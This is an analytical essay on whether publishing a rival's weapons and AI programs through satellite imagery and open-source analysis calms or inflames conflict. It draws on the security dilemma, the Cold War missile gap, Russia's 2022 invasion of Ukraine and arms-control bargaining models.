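# Does exposing a rival's weapons and AI programs make conflict less likely or more likely?

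## What unilateral exposure is and what it could stabilize

In December 2025 three researchers in the United States published the likely location of a new Russian missile base in Belarus. *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, by Duitsman, Eveleth and Lewis, uses commercial satellite images to identify the site as a disused military airfield near Krichev. The base would house the Oreshnik, a nuclear-capable missile that can reach Berlin, Paris and London. The president of Belarus had announced the deployment but would not say where it was, and the president of Ukraine had said his government knew the location but did not name it.

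Unilateral exposure means publishing facts about a state's or company's program without its consent and outside any agreement. Much of it comes from open-source analysts, researchers outside government who work from public material such as commercial satellite images, permits and company records. Their subjects now range from China's missile silos to the AI data centers that the research group Epoch AI lists in a public database. Governments do it too. In 2018, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, revealed a site at Turquz Abad in Iran (i24NEWS, *Satellite images show renewed activity at the Iranian nuclear weapons site*, 2026). Whether exposure makes conflict more or less likely is disputed, and the answer depends partly on what one hopes to stabilize.

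### Inspection, disclosure and secret intelligence

Treaty inspections depend on consent. Under New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, each country could send inspectors to look at the other's deployed warheads and missiles, and the two had agreed on definitions and a way to settle disputes. The treaty expired in February 2026. Duitsman and colleagues thought the Krichev deployment probably broke the treaty, which barred both countries from basing long-range nuclear missiles abroad. But by their account, Russia had called the missile intercontinental when accused of breaking one treaty and intermediate-range when accused of breaking another, and analysts can't settle which it is from a satellite picture.

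A state can also disclose information about its own activities and capabilities, which *A New Role for Transparency* (Florini, 1997) calls transparency. Exposure often relies on such disclosures. The Krichev team began with the Belarusian president's remarks that officials had considered some thirty sites, that he wanted one near the Russian region of Smolensk, that the missiles were not at Slutsk, and that builders had worked unusually fast. Satellite images then showed a lumber mill cleared away in August, a rebuilt railhead of the kind Russia's strategic missile units use, and new buildings across the old runway. On 30 December the Russian and Belarusian defence ministries released film of the Oreshnik on duty, again without giving a location. Journalists at Radio Liberty later matched the film to Krichev, according to NV's *Satellite imagery exposes potential Oreshnik missile site in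 Belarus*.

Governments keep most of what they learn about each other secret, partly because publishing it reveals the source. The Space Review's *Intersections in real time* recounts how the US president released a very sharp photograph of an Iranian launch site in August 2019, and amateur observers quickly identified the spy satellite that took it. An analyst who buys pictures from a company has no such secret to protect, which probably partly explains why so much exposure now comes from outside government.

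### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so both arm. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates this with the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that large threatened any state with a coast, overseas trade or colonies, whatever Britain intended.

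Nobody in such a story has to want war. Suppose two states each choose between restraint and arming. Each most prefers mutual restraint, then arming alone, then both arming, and last, holding back while the other arms. Jervis takes this ranking from Rousseau's tale of hunters who can trap a stag only if none of them chases a rabbit instead. He gives only the order, so the payoff sizes in the table are illustrative. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

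| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A arms | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let p be the probability A assigns to B arming. Restraint gives A an expected payoff of 4(1 − p) + 0p, or 4 − 4p, and arming gives it 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p. Restraint is therefore better only while p is below one third. If A thinks the odds are even, it expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from arming, so it arms, even though it would prefer that neither side did. If A puts the chance at one in five, it expects 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from arming, so it holds back. A has the same aims in both cases but a different estimate of B. B makes the same calculation about A, so any sign that A is nervous gives B a reason to arm as well.

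Exposure acts on p. Pictures of idle missile factories lower it, and pictures of a new missile field raise it.

The threshold also depends on the zero in the table, which is the payoff for holding back when the other side arms. Raising it to 1 makes restraint A's better choice until p reaches one half, while lowering it to −4 makes A arm as soon as p passes one seventh. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drove the dilemma most strongly, and he recalls that around 1960 some American analysts wanted the Soviet Union to harden its missiles against attack because a less vulnerable rival would be less nervous. Exposure can lower this payoff for the exposed side. A map of B's missile bases may reassure A that B has only a few, but it can also make those few easier to hit, which would leave B worse off if it kept showing restraint.

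Information also cannot calm some rivalries, at least not in this way. If arming alone is worth 5 to A, more than mutual restraint, then A does better by arming at every value of p. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in a single round no fact about B changes A's best choice. Jervis notes that repeating the game indefinitely changes this, since each side then has future cooperation to lose.

He also argues that inspection eases the dilemma when each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to. Even perfect inspection could not rule out a later change of intentions, but it would give warning. Unilateral exposure may not have the same effect, because a state reveals something about its intentions when it agrees to inspection, whereas a rival can photograph it from orbit without its consent.

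Without good information, defence ministries tend to fall back on worst-case planning, which means preparing for the strongest force a rival might have rather than the one it most likely has. In the table, this amounts to setting p close to 1. McNamara (1967), then US secretary of defense, defended this as a duty in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech, saying that security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case". He sounded less sure in a later interview, which the National Security Archive has put online. The US Strategic Air Command had wanted ten thousand Minuteman missiles, and he recommended one thousand. He didn't know what the Soviets intended to build, so he based that figure on what they could build in the seven years it took to field the American force. They built less than that. The United States ended up with more missiles than it needed, and McNamara thought this surplus pushed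 the Soviet Union into a massive build-up of its own. He was recalling his own decision, and the Soviet build-up surely had other causes too, but his account shows how planning for the worst case can help create the threat it was meant to guard against.

### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Exposure could affect two kinds of stability. Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to strike first once a confrontation has begun. Arms-race stability is the absence of pressure to build more weapons in answer to a rival. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, defines both for nuclear weapons only and traces both to the fear that an opponent might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. A state with that fear can act on it within minutes by firing or over years by building more weapons. Acton adds that few wars start from this fear alone. The goal is that neither side feels pushed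 to shoot first when relations are already breaking down for other reasons.

The same fact about a rival's weapons can ease an arms race and make a first strike more tempting. By September 1961 American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union had only about 20 launch pads for intercontinental missiles. This was good news for the arms race, since it is hard to justify ten thousand missiles against twenty. But the United States and the Soviet Union were then close to fighting over Berlin, and the small number also made a first strike thinkable. Burr (2001) presents the papers in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, was appalled by the existing war plan, which called for thousands of nuclear weapons, and proposed preparing a limited strike on the few Soviet missiles instead. General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bombers and missiles,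 doubted the low count but still advised President Kennedy to strike first if general war became inevitable, once the key Soviet targets had been located.

Kennedy was more interested in avoiding a war, and the military chiefs did not pursue Kaysen's idea. But early in 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, learned that the Americans had studied a first strike. Acton thinks this partly prompted his decision to send missiles to Cuba. So a finding that should have slowed the American arms buildup instead made a first strike look feasible in Washington, and news of the planning gave Moscow a reason to deploy more missiles.

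### Who learns something from a publication

The American estimate of 1961 was secret. A publication reaches several audiences at once, and each may learn something different.

The exposed state learns what outsiders can see, and that everyone else now knows it. The rival's public may learn of a threat for the first time and press for an answer. Something like this happened in the late 1950s, when officials in Washington argued over how many missiles the Soviets might have in areas American cameras had not covered. Day describes in *Of myths and missiles* how the argument leaked to the press and Democrats used it to accuse President Eisenhower of spending too little on defence. Third parties learn from the exposure too, including allies, neighbours, international inspectors, and hostile states without their own satellites.

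The rival's government, which most arguments about exposure have in mind, may already know what is being exposed. Reuters' *Russia likely placing new hypersonic missiles at former airbase in Belarus* (2025) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the Krichev finding broadly agreed with US intelligence. That is a single anonymous source, but it would be surprising if Washington had missed the base. A case from Iran also suggests prior knowledge. On 9 September 2026, *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) reported that builders at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground Iranian nuclear site, had been busier that year than ever before. President Trump had already threatened to bomb the site, according to *Satellite images reveal surge in building activity at Iranian nuclear site* (Gooch, 2026), so Bermudez's report cannot have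 prompted his threat.

If a government already had the fact, publishing it did not change that government's estimate of p. Any effect on its conduct must come through one of the other audiences: voters who now demand action, allies who can now check what Washington tells them, or an exposed state that moves its weapons because it has seen the pictures.

### From spy satellites to commercial images

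In the first decades of the space age, only the two superpowers could photograph each other's territory from orbit, and they rarely released the pictures. The first successful American system, Corona, flew from August 1960 to May 1972 and searched wide areas, while a second system, Gambit, took close-ups from 1963, according to the National Security Archive. Satellites that delivered pictures in real time followed in 1976. A declassified memo from the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites, quotes President Johnson as saying in 1967 that he knew how many missiles the enemy had because of satellites, a claim the public could not check.

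The monopoly visibly ended in April 1986. While Moscow was playing down rumours of a leak at its Chernobyl nuclear plant, news outlets broadcast pictures of the disaster from an American civilian satellite and a French commercial one. Wilson (2021), in *More to See and More to Hide*, treats this as the turning point and describes what followed. By 2018, 38 countries had reconnaissance or remote-sensing satellites, and 666 such satellites were in orbit. That year the company Planet's fleet reached about 150, enough to photograph the whole Earth every day. When India secretly prepared its 1998 nuclear tests, even American spy satellites had covered the test site only once every three days. Other companies now sell radar images, which work at night and through cloud. In 2019 major news outlets ran stories on nuclear or missile activity in North Korea, Iran and Saudi Arabia that relied mainly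 on outside analysts with satellite pictures.

The pictures still have gaps. Winter cloud over Belarus left the Krichev team without a sharp image after late November. They estimated from the size of the site that it would hold two or three launchers, while the Belarusian president spoke of up to ten missiles in the country. Lewis and Eveleth told Reuters that they were 90 percent certain of the location. RFE/RL reported that an image from February 2026 showed six vehicles that matched the size and proportions of those in the official film. Wilson doubted in 2021 that satellites could reliably track hidden and mobile missiles within the next several years.

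### Four positions

Defenders of exposure say it calms rivals, because facts replace worst-case guesses and neither side has to arm against a force that does not exist. Some critics answer that it helps an attacker, who can target published locations and may be tempted to strike first at weapons it can find. Others say it provokes build-ups, either because a rival's public sees the new weapons and demands a response or because the exposed state adds more to make up for those it can no longer hide. Still others expect exposure to drive programs into deeper secrecy, so that outsiders can see less after each success.

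## The case that exposure calms rivals

People who think exposure calms rivals usually argue that a government can stop preparing for the worst case once it knows what its rival has, and that a state will find it harder to launch a surprise attack if it knows it is being watched.

### Planning against an unknown number

Suppose a defence planner must have at least one missile for each of a rival's, and believes the rival has between 50 and 250. To be safe, the planner orders 250. Satellite images then show that the rival has 100, so the planner can cancel 150. Neither side has to trust the other. The rival gains too, because it faces 100 missiles instead of 250, and if it was also planning for the worst, it can cut its own order.

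If the true figure were 240, the same images would let the planner cancel only 10 missiles. A less fearful planner, who had been building against the middle of the range, would have to add 90.

| | Before the images | Images show 100 | Images show 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds against the top of the range | 250 | 100 | 240 |
| Builds against the middle of the range | 150 | 100 | 240 |

If every number from 50 to 250 was equally likely, the first planner, who planned for the worst, needs 100 fewer missiles on average after seeing the images. The second planner needs the same number on average, because the overestimates and underestimates cancel out. So the argument depends on worst-case planning as well as on facts. It is strongest when a government knows little, fears a lot and faces a rival weaker than it looks. It fails when the rival is about as strong as the planner feared, or when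 the planner had underestimated it.

To calm a planner who prepares for the worst case, exposure also has to lower the planner's highest estimate of the rival's arsenal. A photograph of 100 missiles proves that there are at least 100, but to rule out another 150, analysts have to search everywhere the others could be. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA study of American estimates of Soviet missiles, call this proving a negative. Much unilateral exposure only proves that some weapons exist, as when an analyst finds and publishes a base that nobody had publicly located, such as the one near Krichev. If the planner's range was 50 to 250 missiles and the find accounts for 60, the range becomes 60 to 250, and the planner still builds 250. A systematic count could calm this planner by lowering the upper figure, but a single discovery probably won't.

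### Why rivals can't simply tell each other

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) argues that because war is costly, there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. One reason he gives for their failure to reach it is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. This is why a state with 100 missiles can rarely solve the problem by announcing the number.

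Two states might dispute a territory worth 100, where a war would cost each of them 10. State A thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, so it expects 70 − 10 = 60 from war and will accept nothing less in a settlement. State B thinks A's chance is only 40 percent, so it expects 60 − 10 = 50 from war and will offer A no more than 50. No settlement satisfies both. If both put A's chance at 55 percent, A will accept anything above 45 and B will offer anything up to 65, so both would prefer a settlement between those figures to war.

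Either side could describe its forces to the other, but a weak state gains by exaggerating. A strong one may prefer to hide what it has, because information that shows whether a state is arming can also help an enemy attack it (the transparency–security trade-off). Each therefore has reason to doubt what the other says, but sometimes a state believes a false claim anyway. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of intercontinental missiles, and that June CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact, according to a classified agency history that Bird and Bird reprint. Two years later the Soviet Union had four launchers. Unilateral exposure looks most useful in such cases, because a rival can check a photograph without relying on the word of the state photographed.

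Fearon's other main explanation for war is less helpful to the case. Two states may know everything about each other's forces and still fight because one of them can't credibly promise to behave well later. If B is growing stronger, A may attack now rather than face it in ten years, and pictures of B's new factories would make that problem worse.

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Andrew Kydd (2005) asks what would lead one state to trust another, or believe that it would rather return cooperation than exploit it. This is close to the condition in Jervis's account of the security dilemma, where inspection helps states that would cooperate if they expected cooperation in return. A fact raises trust only if an untrustworthy state would have been less likely than a trustworthy one to produce it. Suppose state A thinks there is a 50 percent chance that state B is trustworthy.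 A trustworthy B would keep its force small with probability 0.8, and an untrustworthy B would do so with probability 0.2. When A sees a small force, its confidence in B rises to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 80 percent. But if B's force is small because its missile is hard to deploy, both kinds of state would be equally likely to have a small force, and A's confidence would stay at 50 percent.

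Kydd's main example of rebuilt trust is the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev accepted unequal missile cuts and withdrew troops and tanks from eastern Europe. A leader who planned to attack would have been unlikely to do either. Such gestures persuade a rival only if it can see them, and outside observers can help it do so.

### The missile gap

The best-documented case of facts replacing fears began in November 1957, a few weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash program. The United States expected to have 65 by 1961.

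The Air Force had no solid evidence for its estimate of 500 Soviet missiles. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, traces the number to an earlier Air Force intelligence prediction of about 500 long-range Soviet bombers. That prediction assumed that a Moscow factory built the bombers in batches of ten. CIA economists studied tail numbers in photographs and found some ending in 10 to 14 and 20 to 24 but none in 15 to 19, so they concluded that the factory built five at a time. After Sputnik, the Air Force dropped its bomber prediction and applied the same number to missiles.

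By early 1960 the agencies no longer believed in a crash program, since the Soviets had tested fewer missiles than expected. Their forecasts were still far too high. The CIA history compares them with the launchers that analysts later established:

| | Actual launchers | Forecast by the Air Force | Forecast by the intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
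| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

Many senators suspected that even these numbers were too low. Thomas Gates, the secretary of defense, had told Congress in January 1960 that there was no missile gap, because intelligence officers now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. This move away from worst-case planning was unpopular. Senator Lyndon Johnson chaired a hearing a week later and said he wanted to know why the yardstick had changed. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, spent the day defending the new forecast, but he had no photographs showing whether the Soviets had deployed any missiles.

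That spring, analysts reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the known test range. The Army's intelligence chief thought this lack of evidence was significant, while the Air Force thought the cameras had missed the missiles. On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane whose targets included two of the suspected sites, and the flights over Soviet territory stopped.

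In August 1960 the agencies could not agree on how many launchers the Soviets would have in mid-1963. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965* gives their competing forecasts. The Army and Navy expected 200, the CIA director 400 and the Air Force 700. The agencies wrote that they had too little direct evidence and had reasoned partly from what Soviet planners would probably want. Budgets may also have influenced the forecasts. Bird and Bird are not surprised that the highest came from the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat. The example above took the planner's upper figure of 250 as given, but in a real government somebody has to propose it, and that person may want the missiles.

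The first film from a Corona satellite came back the same month, with more usable coverage of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights combined. But in mid-1961 the agencies' estimates of Soviet missiles ready to launch still ranged from "a few" to 125, according to a memo in the State Department records. That spring, Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. Over the summer, analysts identified real launch complexes in new photographs, compared the suspected sites with them, and found that many were not launch sites.

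On 21 September 1961, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25 in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (State Department, 1961). By then they thought they had good coverage of more than half the territory where the Soviets were most likely to put such missiles. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50. The agencies forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91.

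But the same evidence confirmed some 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO countries in Europe. The agencies thought the intercontinental force was small because the first Soviet missile was too cumbersome to deploy widely, not because of goodwill, and that the leadership still wanted several hundred launchers as soon as it could get them. In Kydd's terms, they had learned about Soviet capability but almost nothing about whether to trust Moscow.

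### Whether the finding calmed anyone

Johnson had once demanded to know why the guesses about the enemy's missiles were coming down, but he later came to value a more accurate count. As president in 1967, he said that he knew how many missiles the enemy had. He added that the United States had spent $35 or $40 billion on space, and that the knowledge gained from space photography alone "would be worth ten times what the whole program has cost". *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) opens with this remark. Johnson went on to say that the earlier guesses had been far off and that the country had been building things it did not need. He gave no calculation to support his valuation, and did not say which weapons the photographs had made unnecessary or what they would have cost.

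Muszyński-Sulima argues that satellite intelligence cooled the arms race, and notes that American military spending fell as a share of the economy from about 1962 until the escalation in Vietnam in 1965. But that share could also have fallen because the economy grew. His weapons figures are mixed. Between 1964 and 1965, American bombers fell from 1,100 to 800, while intercontinental missiles rose from 860 to 935. In 1964 the CIA thought the Soviet Union had fewer than 200 such missiles.

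The United States kept building missiles for years after learning that the Soviet Union was weak, partly because McNamara had planned for what the Soviets could build in the years ahead. Photographs of existing launchers could not put an upper limit on future production. The photographs may well have helped him resist the Strategic Air Command's request for ten thousand missiles. That would be a large effect, but it is hard to prove because nobody knows what Washington would have built without them.

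American surveillance did not stop the Soviet Union from building about as many intercontinental missiles as the United States had by the end of the 1960s. In 1964 the CIA had judged that the Soviets had given up on matching the American arsenal, apparently because they recognised that the United States would detect the attempt and outbuild them.

Governments kept this knowledge secret, which limits what the missile gap can show about the effects of publishing it. But the secrecy also provides one of the better arguments for publication. U-2 photographs had already disproved the bomber scare by the late 1950s and calmed President Eisenhower, but he could not tell Congress how he knew. Members doubted figures whose source they weren't allowed to see, and kept defence budgets high.

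Some U.S. officials wanted to be more open about satellite reconnaissance. In 1961 someone at the State Department suggested showing Soviet officials a Corona picture, as Richelson recounts in *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976* (2007). The head of the CIA security branch handling the matter objected, mainly because the agency had gone to great lengths to keep the program secret. The U.S. government did not officially admit to having reconnaissance satellites until 1978. The first Corona photographs reached the press in February 1995, according to the CIA (1995).

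The conclusion became public long before the evidence did. Four days after the September 1961 estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had promoted the idea of a missile gap, reported in the *Washington Post* that the Soviets had well under 50 missiles, too few to consider a surprise attack. In October, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric publicly described the American advantage. Americans now had the right number, but they had to trust the same officials and columnists who had given them the wrong one. Today, an open-source analyst can publish the image along with the count.

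The most lasting benefit came later, through treaties. In 1955 Eisenhower proposed that the two countries exchange plans of their military sites and allow each other's planes to photograph them, but Khrushchev refused. American satellites later photographed Soviet sites without his consent. The Soviets protested until 1963, by which time they had a photographic satellite of their own. In the 1972 SALT I agreement, which limited long-range missiles, both governments promised not to interfere with "national technical means of verification", a phrase that meant satellites. Richard Helms, who ran the CIA at the time, called mutual observation crucial to making such a treaty possible. Although it took more than a decade and both sides had cameras, this is probably the strongest evidence from the Cold War that watching a rival without its permission can reduce tensions.

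### Taking away surprise

The second argument concerns war more than arms races. Most spying stops working once the target discovers it, but satellites keep working because a state can't easily hide a tank army from orbit or shoot down a satellite without risking war. Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, build their theory on this difference. A government that knows it is being watched has to expect others to see its troops gather, and an attack brings heavier losses when the victim expects it. The potential victim also has less reason to strike first on a rumour, because it knows it would get a warning.

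During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American satellites photographed eastern Europe, and Kennedy's advisers saw that the Soviet Union's allies had made only minor military preparations. Kennedy concluded, correctly, that Moscow was not getting ready for a major war, as Muszyński-Sulima recounts. Without the photographs, a prudent adviser might have assumed that it was.

Photographs help only if an attack takes longer to prepare than it takes to photograph the preparations and get the pictures to someone who can act. The first Soviet intercontinental missile needed about 24 hours to roll out and fuel. Later missiles needed much less, while Corona satellites still had to drop their film from orbit for a plane to catch. The United States therefore developed separate satellites to detect the heat of a launch. Photographs are better suited to warning of invasions, which take weeks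 to prepare.

Early and Gartzke also tested the idea statistically. Using data on which countries had reconnaissance satellites between 1950 and 2010, they compared how likely pairs of states were to have militarised disputes with high casualties. Such disputes were significantly less likely when either the potential attacker or the potential target had satellites, and the effect was strongest when both did. In a summary for the Lowy Institute, they write that the finding holds after accounting for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

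Statistical significance means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the pattern, not that the effect is large. Because serious disputes between states are rare, even a big proportional drop would mean few wars avoided. Other explanations are harder to rule out, because countries don't acquire satellites at random. The early owners were rich, powerful and mostly nuclear-armed, and other countries had many reasons not to attack them. Controlling for power and alliances helps, but it may not fully separate the effect of satellites from the effects of their owners' other advantages.

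Satellites help defenders watch the border, but they also help attackers choose targets. Early and Gartzke accept this, and answer that when everyone can see an advantage that the weaker side can't undo, the weaker side usually makes concessions instead of fighting. Fearon's model gives the same result, because the terms of a settlement depend on each side's odds of winning. The peace this theory predicts may therefore suit strong states better than weak ones.

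Early and Gartzke's result extends only tentatively to published imagery. Good commercial pictures became widely available around 2000, so their data cover about ten years of them. Their limited test suggests that commercial images also reduce the risk of aggression, and they expect the effect to grow. But the market has changed a lot since their data end. Wilson cites an Air Force count showing that the number of non-American reconnaissance and remote-sensing satellites tripled from nearly 100 in the decade to mid-2018.

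Owning a satellite also differs from relying on published images. An owner can watch the border every day and keep its findings secret, while a reader of published images sees what an analyst chose to look at, as does everyone else. The part of the theory that applies best to published images is that an attacker knows others can see it, since a state can hardly expect to mass an army unnoticed when newspapers can buy pictures of the assembly areas.

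### Russia and Ukraine in 2022

That claim soon faced a severe test. From late 2021, American officials publicly warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. In December they told reporters that the plan could involve as many as 175,000 troops, and in early February 2022 they said that Russia meant to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext. Commercial satellite companies released pictures of the Russian camps and vehicles. Few governments had tried unilateral exposure on this scale before, and the main warning proved correct when Russia invaded later that month.

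Early and Gartzke wrote about Russia's build-up for Good Authority in January 2022. They argued that Russia could no longer surprise Ukraine, so it would need a very large, expensive and risky invasion to win, and that this "could give Putin pause". They also warned that exposure "is not always enough to inhibit aggression". Russia invaded on 24 February.

One war can't refute a claim about probabilities, but this one counts against any confident version of the argument, because the conditions were so favourable to it. The preparations took months, the pictures were public, and the world's best-equipped intelligence services said openly what they thought the pictures meant. Until that January, Ukraine had relied on commercial images and information from other governments, so the case is more relevant to publication than most of the sixty years of data.

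The failure was partly about intentions. Nobody, including Russia, seriously disputed that the troops were there, but Russia denied that they would invade. Early and Gartzke write that satellites help with the "what" of international affairs but not the "why". American officials used secret intelligence to try to show what Russia intended, but outsiders couldn't check it, and several European governments stayed unconvinced almost to the end.

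But better evidence of Russia's intentions would not have stopped Russia from invading, because Russia already knew them. In Fearon's terms, Russia lacked information about the other side. Moscow seems to have expected a short war and badly underestimated how hard Ukraine would fight and how much help it would get. Pictures of Russian tanks could not correct that mistake and may have reinforced it, since some American officials looked at the same forces and expected Kyiv to fall within days.

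Exposure did give Western governments time to prepare sanctions, and it made it harder for Russia to blame Ukraine for starting the war. Writing after the invasion, Gartzke and Early stressed that imagery showed Ukrainian soldiers where Russia was preparing to strike, which made aggression less useful. These effects help a country under attack, but they come after deterrence has failed.

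## The case that exposure helps an attacker

Pictures of Russian camps helped Ukrainian soldiers by showing where the enemy was, and such pictures would also help someone planning an attack. Critics of exposure point out that the facts that might calm a nervous rival, such as how many missiles a state has and where it keeps them, are largely those the rival would need to destroy the missiles.

Political scientists have worked this argument out most carefully for arms control. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals so rarely agree to stop arming, when both would save money by it. They think the usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat, is incomplete, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors look anywhere. They blame a transparency–security trade-off, in which inspectors who can see whether a state is arming will usually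 see other things too, such as which of its bases are weakly defended.

### Two requirements for a deal

In the model, state A bargains with state B over something both want, and B can secretly invest in new weapons. Investing costs B k and gives it a probability λ of having the weapons by the next period. If B succeeds, everyone finds out. If B fails, A may still detect the attempt. A does so with probability τc when B is closed to monitoring and A has only its own spies and satellites. The probability is higher when B admits inspectors. A can respond with sanctions, a build-up of its own or war, all of which the model treats as costly conflict.

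A deal has to be transparent enough that B would rather comply than risk getting caught. It also has to keep B secure, so A must not learn so much from monitoring that it would rather attack than keep the deal.

If B stays closed, A gains no extra military information, so only the transparency requirement matters. A deal is then possible if

δ[λ + τc(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. W is B's expected payoff from a conflict once it has the new weapons, and V is its payoff if A catches it and the deal collapses. W − V is the gain from arming successfully, which B gets with probability λ. The discount factor δ is below 1 because B cares less about the next period than about this one. B pays the cost k immediately.

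The left-hand side is what B risks losing by cheating. A deal spares both states the cost of arming and conflict, and S is the total saving, which is also the most A can offer B as a reward for complying. A will withdraw the reward if it discovers the cheating, either because the investment succeeds, with probability λ, or because it fails and A detects it anyway, with probability τc(1 − λ).

For example, let δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, S = 1, k = 0.05 and W − V = 4. The temptation is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.31, and the expected loss is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τc) = 0.09 + 0.81τc. B therefore complies if τc is at least 0.22 / 0.81, or about 0.27. A deal is possible if A would catch a failed attempt three times in ten, but not if A would catch it only one time in five.

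The next table changes one number at a time and holds the others fixed. In the full model, some of these numbers would change together, because V and S depend partly on how fast B can arm.

| | Temptation to cheat | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Larger gain from arming (W − V = 6) | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Faster arming (λ = 0.2) | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Larger saving from a deal (S = 2) | 0.31 | 0.08 |

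When A's own intelligence isn't good enough, B has to allow inspections, and the security requirement applies. With δ = 0.9, the disputed good is worth 10 over time. Suppose that if the deal collapsed, A would get 6 of this and B would get 3. The remaining 1 is the saving in the example. Coe and Vaynman's condition then holds only if attacking an inspected B is worth no more than about 6.66 to A. If inspections would raise that value to 7, perhaps by showing A where B keeps its missiles, B can't safely accept them. Coe and Vaynman show that without this problem, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

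### From inspection to publication

The model is about a rival's monitoring, so applying it to unilateral exposure is an inference. Publication can raise τc without B's consent. If A's own intelligence gives it a detection probability of 0.2 and outside analysts raise that to 0.3, the deal in the example becomes possible without inspectors.

But the same publication can improve A's prospects in a war and worsen B's. In the model, B can protect itself by refusing access or by ending it after a time, but it can't do either with a satellite photograph on a public website.

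Coe and Vaynman assume that A never mistakes compliance for cheating, but they note that more frequent errors of this kind would make a deal harder to sustain, because A might punish B even if B complied. An analyst who mistakes a warehouse for a missile plant adds to this risk.

Most exposure also happens when nobody is negotiating a deal. It then has no agreement to support, so its effect on the two sides' prospects in a conflict may matter most. Better odds for A need not lead to war, since B could concede more, as in Fearon's model. But B might reasonably worry that A would come back for further concessions.

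### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted assurance that Iraq had given up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but American intelligence could not provide it. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear program before the war, and it concealed most of its biological program for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Inspectors therefore needed to see the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing the programs.

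Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. Almost every inspection Iraq obstructed was at a site of this kind.

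Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off. This seems too strong, because a government that wanted Saddam gone might have found another reason to attack. The recordings are still good evidence that a state without hidden weapons may refuse to prove it if the proof would help its enemies.

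Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit their largest warships but not their armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspaper readers could keep count, and the British Admiralty thought inspections of ship numbers "clearly unnecessary". Checking aircraft production would have required inspectors, because factories could switch from civilian to military work. Britain resisted inspections because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material were dangerously low, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Part of the worry was that France, which Britain had promised to defend against a German attack, might stop believing the promise if it saw the stocks.

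Both sides of the argument about exposure can use this case. Press reports of shipbuilding helped make the naval treaties workable, but publishing the state of Britain's military stocks in a newspaper would have done the damage that Britain feared from inspectors.

A 1951 CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide things but increase the risk of "sensitive disclosures by the US". Negotiations over a missile freeze failed in 1964. The SALT I talks succeeded a few years later, and Coe and Vaynman credit satellites, which could count missiles in fixed silos.

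Satellites were less reliable for tracking the mobile missiles that the INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated, since these could move at night. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms, and the two sides settled on more limited access. At one production plant, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders came to believe that their generals had opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. Other governments that object to exposure on security grounds may sometimes have the same motive.

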